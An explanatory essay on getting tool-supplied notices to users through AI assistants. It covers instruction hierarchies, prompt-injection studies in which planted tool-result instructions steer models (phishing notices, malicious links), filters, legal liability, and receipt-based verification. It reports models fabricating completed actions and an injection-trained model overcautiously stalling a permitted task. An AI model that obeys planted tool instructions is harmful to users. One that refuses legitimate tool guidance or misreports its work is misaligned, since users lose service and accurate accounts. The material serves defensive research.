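OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source, with the document's own fixed rules first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions and the user's. Tool results have "no authority by default", so the model should treat any instruction in them as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this ranking as the core of the document. OpenAI revised the rules in August 2026, but the summary of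 changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention the authority of tools.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule for tool results, search results and documents. The rule also covers what sub-agents return to the main agent, so a request in a tool result to show a notice gains no authority when a sub-agent repeats it in its report. The main agent's instructions to a sub-agent do carry authority.

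In one of OpenAI's examples of an attack, a web page contains an instruction for language models to include a link with the text "Read more" and a particular address. The correct response leaves the link out, because the site might be malicious. A search service could legitimately make almost the same request if its terms required a link to each source.

These rules do not require models to discard what tools return, however. A model can report "Baggage fees may apply" because it is a fact about the fare that the traveller needs. The command matters when the provider wants exact wording or a particular position, or when the model would otherwise leave out the notice as irrelevant to this user. The conflict is therefore strongest for text like the crypto warning, where a good paraphrase isn't enough.

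OpenAI also lets models use judgement about instructions in tool outputs. A model should ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low risk, and ask the user about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects. For example, a baggage notice from an airline's own tool seems intended and harmless, but the same tool might also return an unintended and harmful "notice" telling the traveller to confirm a card number on another site.

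Another of OpenAI's rules requires models to operate within applicable law and to identify any information they add for legal reasons. This gives a model some reason, independent of the tool's output, to show a legally required warning. But the model would have to know for itself what the law requires, because an attacker can write "required by law" in a tool's output just as an airline can.

The developer can resolve the conflict by telling the model to follow instructions in part of a tool result. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop instructs the model to adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences and ignore anything in them that would affect substance. The preferences include ending every reply with "Thank you for shopping at Acme!" and granting any shipping discount the customer wants. The correct answer includes the sentence but refuses free shipping. A travel assistant's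 developer could likewise tell the model to follow instructions in the airline's notice field and nowhere else in the result.

### How models treat a tool's directions

No published test seems to have measured how often models show a notice as a tool's output instructs, paraphrase it or leave it out. The closest evidence is about instructions for what the model should do next.

In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 open models on 197 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. They planted "policy notes" in tool results, each stating a rule that contradicted what the user wanted. The notes were plausible but wrong, like outdated hints from an unmaintained tool. They counted a model as complying if it called the function the note recommended at any point in the same turn.

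Compliance averaged 27.8% and ranged from 17.3% for Watt Tool 8B to 41.1% for Qwen3 32B. On average, models complied in 57.1% of the tasks that they completed without the note but failed with it. They also complied in 14.5% of the tasks that they completed both times, so a correct final result could hide an unnecessary action. The overall rate may be an underestimate because the software added the note only if the model called the relevant tool at the expected moment.

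The figure of about 28% is not an estimate of how often models would show notices. Unlike a baggage notice, the planted notes conflicted with the user's request, and the researchers counted function calls rather than text shown to users. Leading closed models may also behave differently. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom carried out instructions that an attacker had planted in tool results. That is good for security, but a model could achieve it by ignoring all requests in tool results, including legitimate ones.

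Some training has this side effect. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that had to change a password without further help from the user. The task required a verification code, which the assistant could retrieve with its tools. The original model retrieved the code and finished the task, but a version trained to resist prompt injection stopped and asked the user for the code.

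Dhouib and colleagues think the cause is training that teaches models to ignore planted instructions but gives them little reason to follow legitimate ones. Their method trains a model to respond to a tool result containing an attack as the original model responded to the same result without the attack. Many of the training tasks require the model to follow a tool's guidance. In AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack, the method cut the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. It lowered the model's success on tasks without attacks by one percentage point, compared with seven for an earlier method that resisted attacks equally well. Models can therefore learn to resist attacks without ignoring everything a tool asks, although these tests measured whether models completed tasks, not whether they displayed notices.

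A notice may also disappear before the model sees it, because some hosts filter tool results. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a filter that deletes instructions whether they are hostile or harmless. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 48% to 3%, but it also lowered task success from 82% to 71% when there was no attack. The researchers examined 13 cases in which the filter had done harm, and 11 contained harmless instructions essential to the task.

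*AttriGuard* (2026) includes a step that turns commands into neutral descriptions and deletes text presented as a message to an AI assistant. The step is meant to leave names and numbers unchanged, but if a host gave its model only the rewritten version, the model could not copy a notice word for word.

Other filters try to detect attacks, and some flag harmless text far too often. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% from τ-bench, although the flagged outputs contained no instructions. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged 0.0% and 0.7%. ProtectAI v2 had flagged only about 1% of ordinary web pages and emails, so a host should test a detector on real tool results, including any notices the host has agreed to show.

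A direct test of notices would be fairly simple. Researchers could have a tool return the same fare and notice as a labelled field, as a request to the model, and as a field that the developer's instructions authorise. They could count how often the model copies the notice exactly, paraphrases it or omits it.

### Getting the notice to the user

A provider can put the request in the tool result without anyone's help. The more dependable routes need the host's cooperation:

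| Route | Who sets it up | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the tool result | Provider | Facts the user would want anyway | No authority by default, and a filter may remove it |
| Rule in the developer's instructions | Host | Notices that depend on the conversation | The model may forget or reword it |
| Notice displayed by the application | Host | Exact wording and prominence | The software must know when the notice applies |

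Models often break rules in the developer's instructions, even though those rules have authority. Yu and colleagues wrote 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The agent received policy instructions and tools, then dealt with a customer played by another model. They checked whether the agent achieved the right outcome and whether it followed the required process, which included giving notices.

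Across seven models, 69.29% of the 840 runs achieved the right outcome, but only 13.81% also followed the process. GLM-5.1 did best, doing both in 21.67% of its runs. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.29% of runs achieved the right outcome but only 5.71% also followed the process. A bank that checked only outcomes, such as whether the agent had filed a dispute correctly, would have missed most of the failures.

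These rates include errors other than missing notices, such as acting in the wrong order, using a tool without permission or making a misleading promise, and a single error was enough for an agent to fail. A model did much of the grading, and it probably wasn't too harsh. An expert who reviewed 120 of the runs used to develop the grading agreed with 95.40% of the model's failing verdicts but only 69.70% of its passing ones. The reviewers were software engineers rather than lawyers, and Yu and colleagues do not present a failure as proof that an agent broke the law.

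In the benchmark's usual setup, the agent drafts a dispute and the software files it only after the customer has confirmed the details. A bank could also have the software hold the dispute until the notice about written confirmation has appeared, so that a model that omitted the notice couldn't file it. Yu and colleagues did not try this, since they checked notices only after the conversation ended.

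When the wording of a notice is fixed, the safest choice is for the application to display it with ordinary code, so the model can't change its words or position. But the model's own text can still undermine the notice. For example, if the model writes "no extra charges" above "Baggage fees may apply", the traveller may well believe the more reassuring sentence.

Letting a tool show text directly to users also creates a security risk, because anyone who gained control of the notice field could use it to send users to a fraudulent site. The host can reduce this risk by approving each notice in advance and accepting from the tool only a short code that identifies the notice.

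If the host offers neither route, a provider can still make its notice more likely to be shown by writing it as a fact about the offer. A field labelled "baggage_terms" looks less like an attack than a sentence beginning "You must tell the user", though nobody seems to have compared the two.

### Who is responsible for a missing notice

Suppose a booking site's tool returns a hotel room at $180 a night, with a notice that the hotel adds a $35 resort fee. The assistant, which a separate company runs, reports the price but omits the notice, so the guest learns about the fee at the front desk. The hotel is the seller, the booking site is the tool provider, and the assistant's company is the host.

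The basic US test for deception is settled. A practice is deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead a consumer, the consumer's interpretation is reasonable, and the point is material (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic UDAP*). Here a guest could reasonably take $180 as the full nightly price, and an extra $35 a night could easily change which hotel they choose. The law also prohibits unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A guest can hardly avoid a fee that the assistant never mentioned, but might struggle to show that the injury was substantial.

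How far this test applies to a language model's mistakes is still disputed. Gillis and colleagues argue that some of the false content chatbots invent plausibly counts as deception. Their article is mainly about discrimination in lending and does not discuss dropped notices. The case against the host in the hotel example may be stronger than the one they describe, because the host had the correct information and showed the guest only part of it.

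The host might point to a general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Gillis and colleagues doubt this would be enough, especially where people expect authoritative advice. Under FTC guidance, standard disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. In a 2022 case against the fuel-card company FleetCor, a federal court held that tiny print did not correct the overall impression left by advertisements promising fuel savings. It is settled that fine print can fail to protect an advertiser, but extending that to a chatbot's standing warning is an argument by analogy.

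In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a mistake made by the chatbot on its website. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The correct policy was on another page of the site, but the tribunal did not expect the customer to check one page against the other. It also rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada was also both the seller and the company running the chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between separate companies.

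There is no settled rule for how a court would divide responsibility in the hotel example. The host is the most obvious target, because its assistant produced the misleading answer. The booking site can show that it supplied the notice, though its position would be weaker if it had buried the fee in a long block of text or knew that the host regularly omitted the notice. The hotel must follow the fee rule in its own advertising, but it could argue that another company's assistant wrote this advertisement, unless the hotel ran the assistant itself.

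Contracts can shift the cost between these companies. Under Anthropic's policies, for example, businesses that build on Claude accept responsibility for ensuring that it is used appropriately on their platforms. A booking site could require hosts to display its notices and cover any losses if they don't. Such terms determine which company pays in the end, but they generally don't prevent a regulator, or a guest who never agreed to them, from bringing a claim.

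The answer also depends on the industry and the state. The Department of Transportation has its own ban on unfair and deceptive practices by US airlines. Providers of consumer financial services face an additional federal ban on "abusive" practices, which Gillis and colleagues think could cover a mortgage company's chatbot that misstates repayment terms. Every state also has a consumer protection law, and consumers can generally sue under it. However, 21 states exempt insurance companies and seven exempt most lenders, so a customer who never saw a required warning might have a claim under the law of one state but not another.

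## Inserting tool output by code instead of by the model

A host can use ordinary code to show prices and conditions, as well as notices that must appear word for word. In some designs the model writes nothing, while in others it writes the whole answer and code checks parts of it.

### Returning the tool result as the answer

An agent normally calls tools in a loop until the model writes an answer. With direct return, the software exits the loop as soon as the tool has run and shows the user the tool's output, so the model cannot rewrite it.

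Several agent frameworks let developers return a tool's output to the user without the model rewriting it. In LangChain, each tool has a *return_direct* setting, which is off by default. LlamaIndex has a setting with the same name, which takes effect only if the model called no other tool at the same time, according to LlamaIndex's *Controlling Agent Reasoning Loop with Return Direct Tools*. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the model processes tool results by default, but a developer can make the output of the first tool, or of any tool on a list, the final answer. This doesn't work for tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, because their results always go back to the model.

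Direct return suits a request that one call answers completely, such as a bank balance, but it suits the fare search less well. The traveller sees exactly what the tool returns, so the provider has to return readable text rather than JSON. That text will also be the same whatever the traveller asked. Someone who wrote "Which of these can I cancel?" would get all three offers and have to find offer C themselves.

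It can also be hard to decide in advance which tools should end the loop. A fare search may be all one traveller needs, while another also wants a hotel. In the LangChain forum thread *Prevent last LLM call after tool calls*, eric-burel objected that developers have to define certain tools as always stopping the agent. An older LangChain guide, *How to let agent return tool results directly*, has the model decide for each call by filling in an extra field. This is more flexible, but the model decides before it sees the result, so an empty result could go straight to the traveller with no explanation.

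These settings can fail in small ways that developers should test for. The example in Agno's *Stop After Tool Call* applies the setting to a web search function but not to the news search that comes with it, so the model may call the news search and write the answer as usual. In Google's Agent Development Kit, the contributor ItsMacto found that skipping the model's summary could leave a response with no text, so the screen appeared stuck. Another developer reported in *Handling Direct Tool Responses and Output Extraction with MCP Tools in LangGraph* that direct return stopped working after switching to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol.

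### Cards and tables beside the model's text

A host can show tool data in a card or table beside the model's text, bypassing the model without ending the conversation. In Hoang's flight-search conversations, this roughly doubled the share of turns that were entirely right.

MCP Apps, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, standardises such cards. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* sets out the sequence, which for a fare search would go roughly like this:

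1. The airline's server lists its fare tool, with a pointer to a web page template that has slots for prices and conditions.
2. The model calls the tool.
3. The host opens the template in a sandboxed frame, a part of the screen that has no access to the rest of the application.
4. The host passes the tool result to the frame.
5. Code in the template writes $214.60 beside offer A.

A bug in the template could still put offer B's price beside offer A. The error would probably appear every time, so a test before release should find it. But a model may copy the same fare correctly a hundred times and then miscopy it.

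The provider designs the template, so an airline could build "Baggage fees may apply." into the card. The host can inspect the template when it connects to the server, before any traveller sees it. But if a host doesn't support MCP Apps, the tool returns only text and the model writes the answer. The core protocol has a weaker option, a label that providers can use to mark part of a result as meant for the user, the assistant or both. Model Context Protocol describes these labels as information the host can use, so a provider can't rely on them to get a notice shown.

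### How much of the result the model sees

If the traveller asks about the card, the model needs access to what the card shows. A tool result has three fields for data. The content field usually holds text, structuredContent holds labelled data, and _meta holds extra material for the application.

Under OpenAI's *Reference* for ChatGPT apps, the model and the card both receive content and structuredContent, but only the card receives _meta. In one draft of Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns*, the model receives structuredContent only when content is empty, while in another Model Context Protocol draft the model never receives it. The core specification does not specify whether the model should receive structuredContent.

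*What MCP clients actually do with tool results* is a survey of the source code of 19 open-source programs that connect models to tools. *What MCP clients actually do with tool results* sorts them into four groups. Suppose the fare tool puts "Showing 3 offers" in content and the offers themselves in structuredContent:

| What the program sends the model | Programs | What the model knows |
|---|---|---|
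| content only | 10 | That there are three offers |
| structuredContent if there is any, otherwise content | 4 | Every price and condition |
| Both | 4 | Every price and condition |
| Both, or structuredContent alone if content is empty | 1 | Every price and condition |

If the traveller then asked which fare they could cancel, the model in ten of the programs would have to search again or guess, even though the answer was on the screen. The survey recommends this arrangement to keep large datasets out of every model's context, but by its own count, nine of the 19 programs would still send the model the full data.

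To test closed products, Beno (2026), in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, put a different random code in each field and asked the model to report every code it could see. A code could appear in the answer only if the model had received it. In Cursor, a coding application, the model received only the `content` field. When that field was empty, the model received nothing, even though Cursor displayed the full data to the user in a card. Cursor replied that this was unintended.

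In the same test, Claude Code and the desktop apps for Claude and ChatGPT all used structuredContent rather than content when both fields had data. Two Anthropic engineers described the reverse in a talk summarised in Agentic AI Foundation's *Anthropic's Lessons from Building MCP Apps*, where content hides structuredContent from the model. According to OpenAI's reference, the model gets both. Beno ran the tests around the start of August 2026, and the products may have changed since, but a provider can't tell from the documentation alone whether the model has seen a fare's conditions.

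Data can also fail to reach the card. One developer reported that a ChatGPT card received nothing while the model answered correctly from the same result (*Widget receives toolOutput*), and another found that Cursor removed _meta before passing the result to the card (*MCP Apps*). These failures support the advice in OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* that providers return enough information for the model to finish the job without a card.

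### When the text contradicts the card

The model's message can still contradict a correct card, for example by telling the traveller that all three fares are refundable. Nobody seems to have measured whether people believe the card or the message when the two conflict.

Giving the model less data changes the risk of error but doesn't remove it. If the model receives only "Showing 3 offers", it has no prices to miscopy, but it may guess the answer when the traveller asks a question. With the full result, it can answer but may still mistype a fare that the card above shows correctly.

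Developers have only partial control over this text. In *Control message after app tool call*, a developer complained that ChatGPT kept writing its own summary instead of the message the tool had supplied. To reduce repetition, OpenAI lets developers attach a short description of the card, which the model receives when the card loads. The *MCP Apps Patterns* draft suggests that the tool result include a request such as "do not describe the chart contents in your response". Like a request to show a notice, this request has no authority by default, so the provider can't count on the model to follow it.

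The card can also change after the model has read the result. If the traveller re-sorts the offers by price, highest first, "the first one" means offer C. According to the Model Context Protocol's patterns page, a card can send the model an update on what the user is looking at. The host holds the update until the user's next message and passes on only the latest version, so re-sorting the list many times uses no extra tokens. If the card's developer doesn't add these updates, the model may answer a question about the wrong offer.

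### Placeholders that code fills

The model can also write the sentences and leave placeholders for the data. The host stores the tool result, gives each value a name, and tells the model to write that name wherever the value should appear. Code then replaces each name with its value before the user sees the text.

A host can set this up after a tool finishes but before the model receives the result. Google's *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents* describes code that runs at this point for a related purpose. The code stores large results outside the model's context and gives the model a modified version, because Google thinks prompt instructions alone can't solve the problem.

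Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues described an earlier form of the idea, SymGen, in 2024. The model mixed ordinary text with symbolic references to fields in the source data. This made the text easier for people to check, since they could see where each value was supposed to come from.

For the fare search, the model might write:

> Offer A is the cheapest at {A.price}, but it is {A.refund}. Offer B costs {B.price}, with {B.bag}. {hold} {notice}

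After the code has filled the gaps, the traveller reads:

> Offer A is the cheapest at $214.60, but it is non-refundable. Offer B costs $238.10 and includes one bag. Prices are held for 20 minutes. The fare includes taxes. Baggage fees may apply.

The model can't round $214.60 to $215 or drop half of the notice, because it writes neither. It could leave out {notice} altogether, but code can check for required placeholders and add any that are missing. Other mistakes are harder to catch:

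| What the model writes | What the traveller would read | Can code catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Offer D costs {D.price}" | An unfilled gap | Yes, there is no offer D |
| "Offer A comes with {A.bag}" | An unfilled gap | Yes, the tool returned nothing about bags for offer A |
| "Offer A costs $215" | "Offer A costs $215" | Yes, if the host rejects prices typed outside a placeholder |
| "Offer A is the cheapest at {B.price}" | "Offer A is the cheapest at $238.10" | Not by checking that the price is real |
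| "Offer B costs {B.price} and has free seat selection" | "Offer B costs $238.10 and has free seat selection" | No |

The fourth row is probably the most dangerous, because $238.10 is a real fare from the tool and only the sentence around it is false. A host can reduce the risk by making each placeholder insert more of the offer. If {A} always prints "Offer A ($214.60, non-refundable)", the model can't attach offer B's price to offer A's name. It could still write "{A} is the one you can cancel", but the traveller would then read "Offer A ($214.60, non-refundable) is the one you can cancel" and could see the contradiction.

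But larger placeholders make the prose stiffer. An answer that mentions offer A three times would repeat its price and condition each time. Even small placeholders can cause grammatical errors. "There is {B.bag}" works for one bag but not for two, and many languages have far more word endings to match than English does.

Comparisons need extra work too. A traveller might want to know that offer B costs $23.50 more than offer A, but the tool did not return that difference. The host would have to provide a placeholder that subtracts one price from the other, or let the model do the arithmetic and write the result itself.

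### Quotations that code checks

For long passages, such as an airline's fare rules, the host can let the model write out a quotation and have code check it. The model marks the quoted words and names the field they came from, and the code looks for the same words in the stored result. If it can't find them, the host can ask the model to try again or print the original passage. For example, "Baggage fees will apply" would fail if the airline wrote "Baggage fees may apply". Unlike CopyGen, which corrects a copy while the model is writing it, this check needs only the finished text, so it works with closed models.

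An exact quotation can still mislead by stopping too early. If the rules read, "Refunds are available only if the airline cancels the flight," the model could quote "Refunds are available" and pass an exact-match check. Requiring whole sentences would fix this case, but would not help when the exception is in the next sentence. For mandated text, the code should compare the quotation with the complete notice, so that quoting only part of it, such as "Fare includes taxes.", fails. If the host already knows which notice applies, inserting it with a placeholder is simpler and needs no check.

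### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Checking numbers is more complicated than checking quotations, because "$214.60", "$215" and "about $215" can all be acceptable versions of the same fare. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposed a way to declare which versions are acceptable and to show users which numbers have passed the check. Its main example is a question about economic statistics.

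The data service first returns each value as a structured claim:

c = ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩

The indicator is what the number measures, such as economic growth, and the entity is what the measurement is about, such as a country. v\* is the reference value, u is its unit, and m holds details such as the dataset version. The host then instructs the model to wrap each number from the tool in a tag that names the claim.

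The verifier is ordinary code in the part of the application that displays the answer. It finds the claim named in each tag and compares its value with the number the model wrote, v̂, under a declared policy. The policy can allow one or more kinds of match:

- Exact equality requires v̂ = v\*.
- Rounding requires both numbers to round to the same value.
- An alias allows an agreed change of scale, such as "$1.2K" for $1,200.
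- Tolerance allows a difference up to a stated limit, as long as the model includes a word such as "about".

The number passes if it meets any of the rules that the policy allows. For offer A, at $214.60, the results would be:

| Policy | "$215" | "about $215" | "$215.49" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Rounding to the nearest dollar | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Tolerance of 1%, with a qualifier | Fails | Passes | Fails |

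The last column shows a weakness in the rounding rule, which Solatorio defines for d decimal places as

round_d(v̂) = round_d(v\*)

Both $215.49 and $214.60 round to $215, so the rule accepts $215.49, even though rounding the fare would not produce that figure. A host could prevent this by accepting only the exact fare or the rounded fare.

Finally, the application marks each verified number, with details of its source, and shows a warning for each number that fails the check. Numbers without a tag appear unmarked, and users should treat them as unverified.

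In Solatorio's worked example, a user asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The tool returns 5.69201612823412, and the model writes 5.69%. The rounding is sensible, but the application adds a warning because the policy requires exact equality. The model also writes that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although the tool's output does not call the figure a projection. The verifier cannot detect this error because it checks only the number. If the policy had allowed rounding to two decimal places, the application would have marked the number as verified despite the unsupported word "projected".

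Solatorio proved several properties of the system, mostly in a few lines because they follow directly from how the verifier works. A number gets the mark only if it matches a claim under the policy, and every correctly tagged number that matches gets it. A number with a missing or unknown tag never gets the mark. Making the policy stricter never adds marks. A model can't obtain the mark by writing "verified" or typing a tick, because the display code decides the status. However, a reader might mistake a typed tick for the real mark unless the host removes it.

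These proofs do not cover the sentence around the number. The matching rules compare values and units but do not check whether the sentence is about the right entity or time. If the model wrote "Offer B costs $214.60" and tagged the price with offer A's claim, the price would pass. A traveller who opened the details behind the mark could find the mistake, but many would take the mark as a reason not to look. Solatorio acknowledges the broader danger that people will read a mark on a number as approval of the whole answer.

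The paper contains no measured evaluation. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged numbers with "reasonable recall" but gives no figures, and leaves how users respond to the marks for later research. If a model often omits the tags, correct numbers will appear without marks, and users may learn to ignore the difference. An invented fare of $199 would then look much like any other price. A host could instead refuse to show any price that has not passed the check, which would stop the invented fare but would also block some correct ones.

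The system also cannot mark numbers that the tool did not return, such as the $23.50 difference between offers A and B, which has no claim of its own. Solatorio proposes checking such calculations in a future version.

### Spoken answers

A voice assistant can't show users a card or a verification mark. Direct return works for a short result, but few people would listen to forty offers read aloud.

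Placeholders work better with speech. If the host produces a written answer and a speech program reads it out, code can fill in the fares before the program starts reading. Some models generate audio directly, which leaves no finished text for code to fill. With these models, the host would have to pause the model and play the exact fare or notice in a separate voice. It could also send the card to the traveller's phone, though that won't help someone who is driving.

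## Who can check what the user was shown

Checking whether an agent relayed a tool result faithfully requires comparing the result with the text that reached the user. The host application has both. The user normally has only the text and the tool provider has only the result, so neither can check without getting the other from someone else.

Several proposals rely on receipts, which are signed records of a tool call and its result. Receipts combine two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and signatures. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it is infeasible to find a second text with the same code. A signature is a code calculated from some data and a secret key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly that data, but the data can still be wrong.

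### What the host can check

A host can run a trained detector on each answer, or it can compare the answer with receipts. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a receipt system called NabaOS that works in five steps:

1. The model requests a tool, and the host's software makes the call.
2. The software writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and some extracted facts. It signs the receipt with a key that the model never receives.
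3. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID. It writes an answer and tags each factual claim with a receipt ID and a label, such as direct tool output, inference or a statement that the tool found nothing.
4. Code looks up each receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.
5. The user sees the answer with trust labels such as "Fully Verified" or "Ungrounded".

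Ordinary code extracts the facts. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter that lists the fields to copy, such as dates or prices. If the adapter for the fare search copied the three prices but not the refund rules, the receipt couldn't be used to check a claim about refunds.

The published formula for the signature is

signature = HMAC(ID, tool name, input hash, output hash, time; secret key)

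where HMAC is a standard method of signing with a secret key. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the formula includes neither that number nor the extracted facts. A host should therefore sign those fields too, or extract them again from the stored output, which the signature does protect through its hash.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages. A third were correct, and the rest contained planted errors of six types, in equal numbers. The fare examples here are invented:

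| Planted error | Example from a fare search | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never ran | "I checked the seat map" | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | "The airline has no flights that day" | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | Offer A at $241.60 | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | "I found five offers" | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as fact | "Offer A is about to sell out" | 82.3% |
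| A web source the agent never opened | A link to an unread page of fare rules | 78.4% |

The check raised false alarms on 4% of correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds. The best alternative, a small trained classifier, caught 68% of errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct answers. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91% for the receipts, but the six rates in the table average 87%. Basu also lists the extra cost per request as zero, although the model uses tokens to write the tags.

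The planted errors are the ones the system was built to find, and none is a dropped condition. In the original fare answer, the code could flag "free seat selection" because it matches no recorded fact, and perhaps "about $215", depending on the matching rule. Like a support score, the code would not detect that "non-refundable" is missing. To catch an omission, the host needs a separate rule that marks the item as required. Such a rule is easy to write for the airline's fixed notice but harder for a condition that matters only to some travellers.

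Basu acknowledges that a misleading paraphrase can pass too. For example, "Prices are held for at least 20 minutes" contains the right number, but the airline promised only 20 minutes.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) checks a narrower set of claims. A separate program between the host and its tools signs a receipt for every call, recording whether the call ran and whether it succeeded. The software can't sign the model's own prose, so if the model writes "I've booked your flight", the agent's memory can't store that sentence as a verified fact.

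Before the user sees an answer, a small language model looks for claims that the agent has completed an action, such as sending an email. Code then looks for a receipt showing that the same action succeeded on the same target. An answer with no claims of completed actions passes without further checks. The fare answer would therefore pass, including the invented seat selection, because it only describes offers.

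On 250 test answers, the checker was right 93.2% of the time. On 60 answers that followed live tool calls, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 good answers. Seven of those false alarms were sentences that reported a failed attempt, which a host should want an agent to do when its tool has broken. Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each one leads only to a retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work.

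A genuine receipt can also end up beside the wrong sentence. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by recording where each claim starts and ends in the answer, along with its hash, the source passage and the steps that led to it. The verifier extracts the text at those positions and checks that it matches. When the researchers swapped claims, sources and runs between receipts, the verifier caught 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. When they moved only the claims, the combined receipt caught 99% of the swaps, while a citation with a separate log caught 18%.

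The receipt shows which passage a claim cites but not whether the passage supports it. Hu and colleagues tried a simple test that accepts a claim if at least half of its words, excluding one-letter words, appear in the source. The test accepted all 16 false claims designed to resemble their sources. It would also accept "Offer A is refundable", because "offer" and "refundable" appear in "Offer A: $214.60, non-refundable". A stricter test that looked for contradictions still accepted about 7% of the unsupported claims in a separate set.

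All three systems rely on the software that records the calls to do so accurately. They can help an honest host catch its model's mistakes, but they offer little protection against a dishonest host that controls that software.

### What the user can check

A traveller who has only the answer can't tell whether it matches the tool result. The host could attach the original result, either as data or in a card that the airline designed, and software on the traveller's phone could compare it with the answer. But if the host could have altered the original, the traveller also needs the airline's signature on it. The marks in Proof-Carrying Numbers don't solve this problem, because the host's display code adds them.

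The signatures in Basu's system wouldn't help the traveller, because HMAC uses the same secret key to create and check a signature. The traveller would need that key to check a receipt, and could then use it to forge one. A public-key signature avoids this because the airline signs with a private key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signature.

A traveller with a complaint may also have to prove what the assistant wrote. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VCT* that screenshots are easy to forge, exported text is easy to edit, and share links often lead to records that the company can change. In their system, the user's device and the company's server both sign a hash that covers all the conversations in the account, including edited prompts and regenerated answers. Neither side can then replace an answer without leaving a mismatch. The security data added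 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 KB of text.

Each record in Xing and colleagues' system holds the question, the answer, the model's settings, details of any uploaded files and the time, but no separate tool result. The traveller could use such a record to prove that the assistant never mentioned baggage fees, but would still need the airline's signed result to prove that the tool had returned the notice.

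### What the provider can check

A service that an agent calls, such as an airline, can sign a record of its side of the exchange. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the service should sign the receipt because the agent's operator could alter its own logs.

Under this design, the airline would sign hashes of the request it received and the result it sent. It would encrypt this receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, then publish it in a log that makes later changes detectable. If the owner had the result that the host claimed to have received, they could hash it and check whether it matched the hash in the receipt. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop.

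The airline signs its data before the model writes the answer, so the signature proves what the airline sent but not what appeared on the traveller's screen.

The set of receipts may also be incomplete. Figuera notes that if a log returned ten receipts and withheld ten others, the ten it returned would still pass every check. An agent that never called the airline would leave no receipt. Services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

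To find out what the traveller saw, the airline would need:

- the final text, after any filters and display code had changed it;
- a link between that text and a particular call, so that the host couldn't submit a good answer from another search;
- a reason to trust whoever reports the text, since a signature identifies the reporter but doesn't make the report accurate.

### AEX: signing the path from request to answer

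*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to create the link. The service that runs the model hashes the request and the complete answer separately, then signs the two hashes together. Since the host sends the tool result to the model as part of a request, the signature could show that a request containing this result produced this answer. An auditor could then compare the result in the request with the airline's signed copy. The host can choose which fields of the request the hash covers, and it would have to include the messages for this check to work.

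Other software may legitimately change the answer before the user sees it. In AEX, each company that changes it signs a receipt with the hash before the change, the hash after it and a label for the rule it applied. For the fare search, the chain might be:

model's answer (H₁) → privacy filter removes a card number (H₂) → travel app adds the airline's notice (H₃)

The checker confirms that each receipt starts with the hash that ended the previous one, and that H₃ matches the delivered text. If someone deleted "non-refundable" after the last signature, H₃ would no longer match. But if the travel app deleted it and declared the change as "shorten answer", the chain would still be valid. Guan states that a signed change need not be correct or reasonable.

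AEX also covers answers that arrive in pieces. Each new piece updates a running hash:

chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, hash of piece i)

Removing or reordering a piece changes the final value, and an answer that breaks off lacks the final signature. The traveller's software could therefore detect that the connection had failed before the baggage notice arrived.

According to Guan, a valid chain also doesn't prove that the answer is true, that the claimed version of the model wrote it, or that the service used no hidden instructions or searches. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer vouched for that text, so a travel app could sign one answer and display another.

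The prototype verified answers in a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the test. It ran on one computer with a simulated model, so these figures show that the calculations are fast, but not how well AEX would work across real companies.

### Attested hardware and notarised sessions

Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the host. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that runs code in isolation and issues a signed statement (an attestation) identifying that code. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used one to prove that an agent's answer had gone through a particular safety check (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*). The check's code is public, while the agent's instructions stay private.

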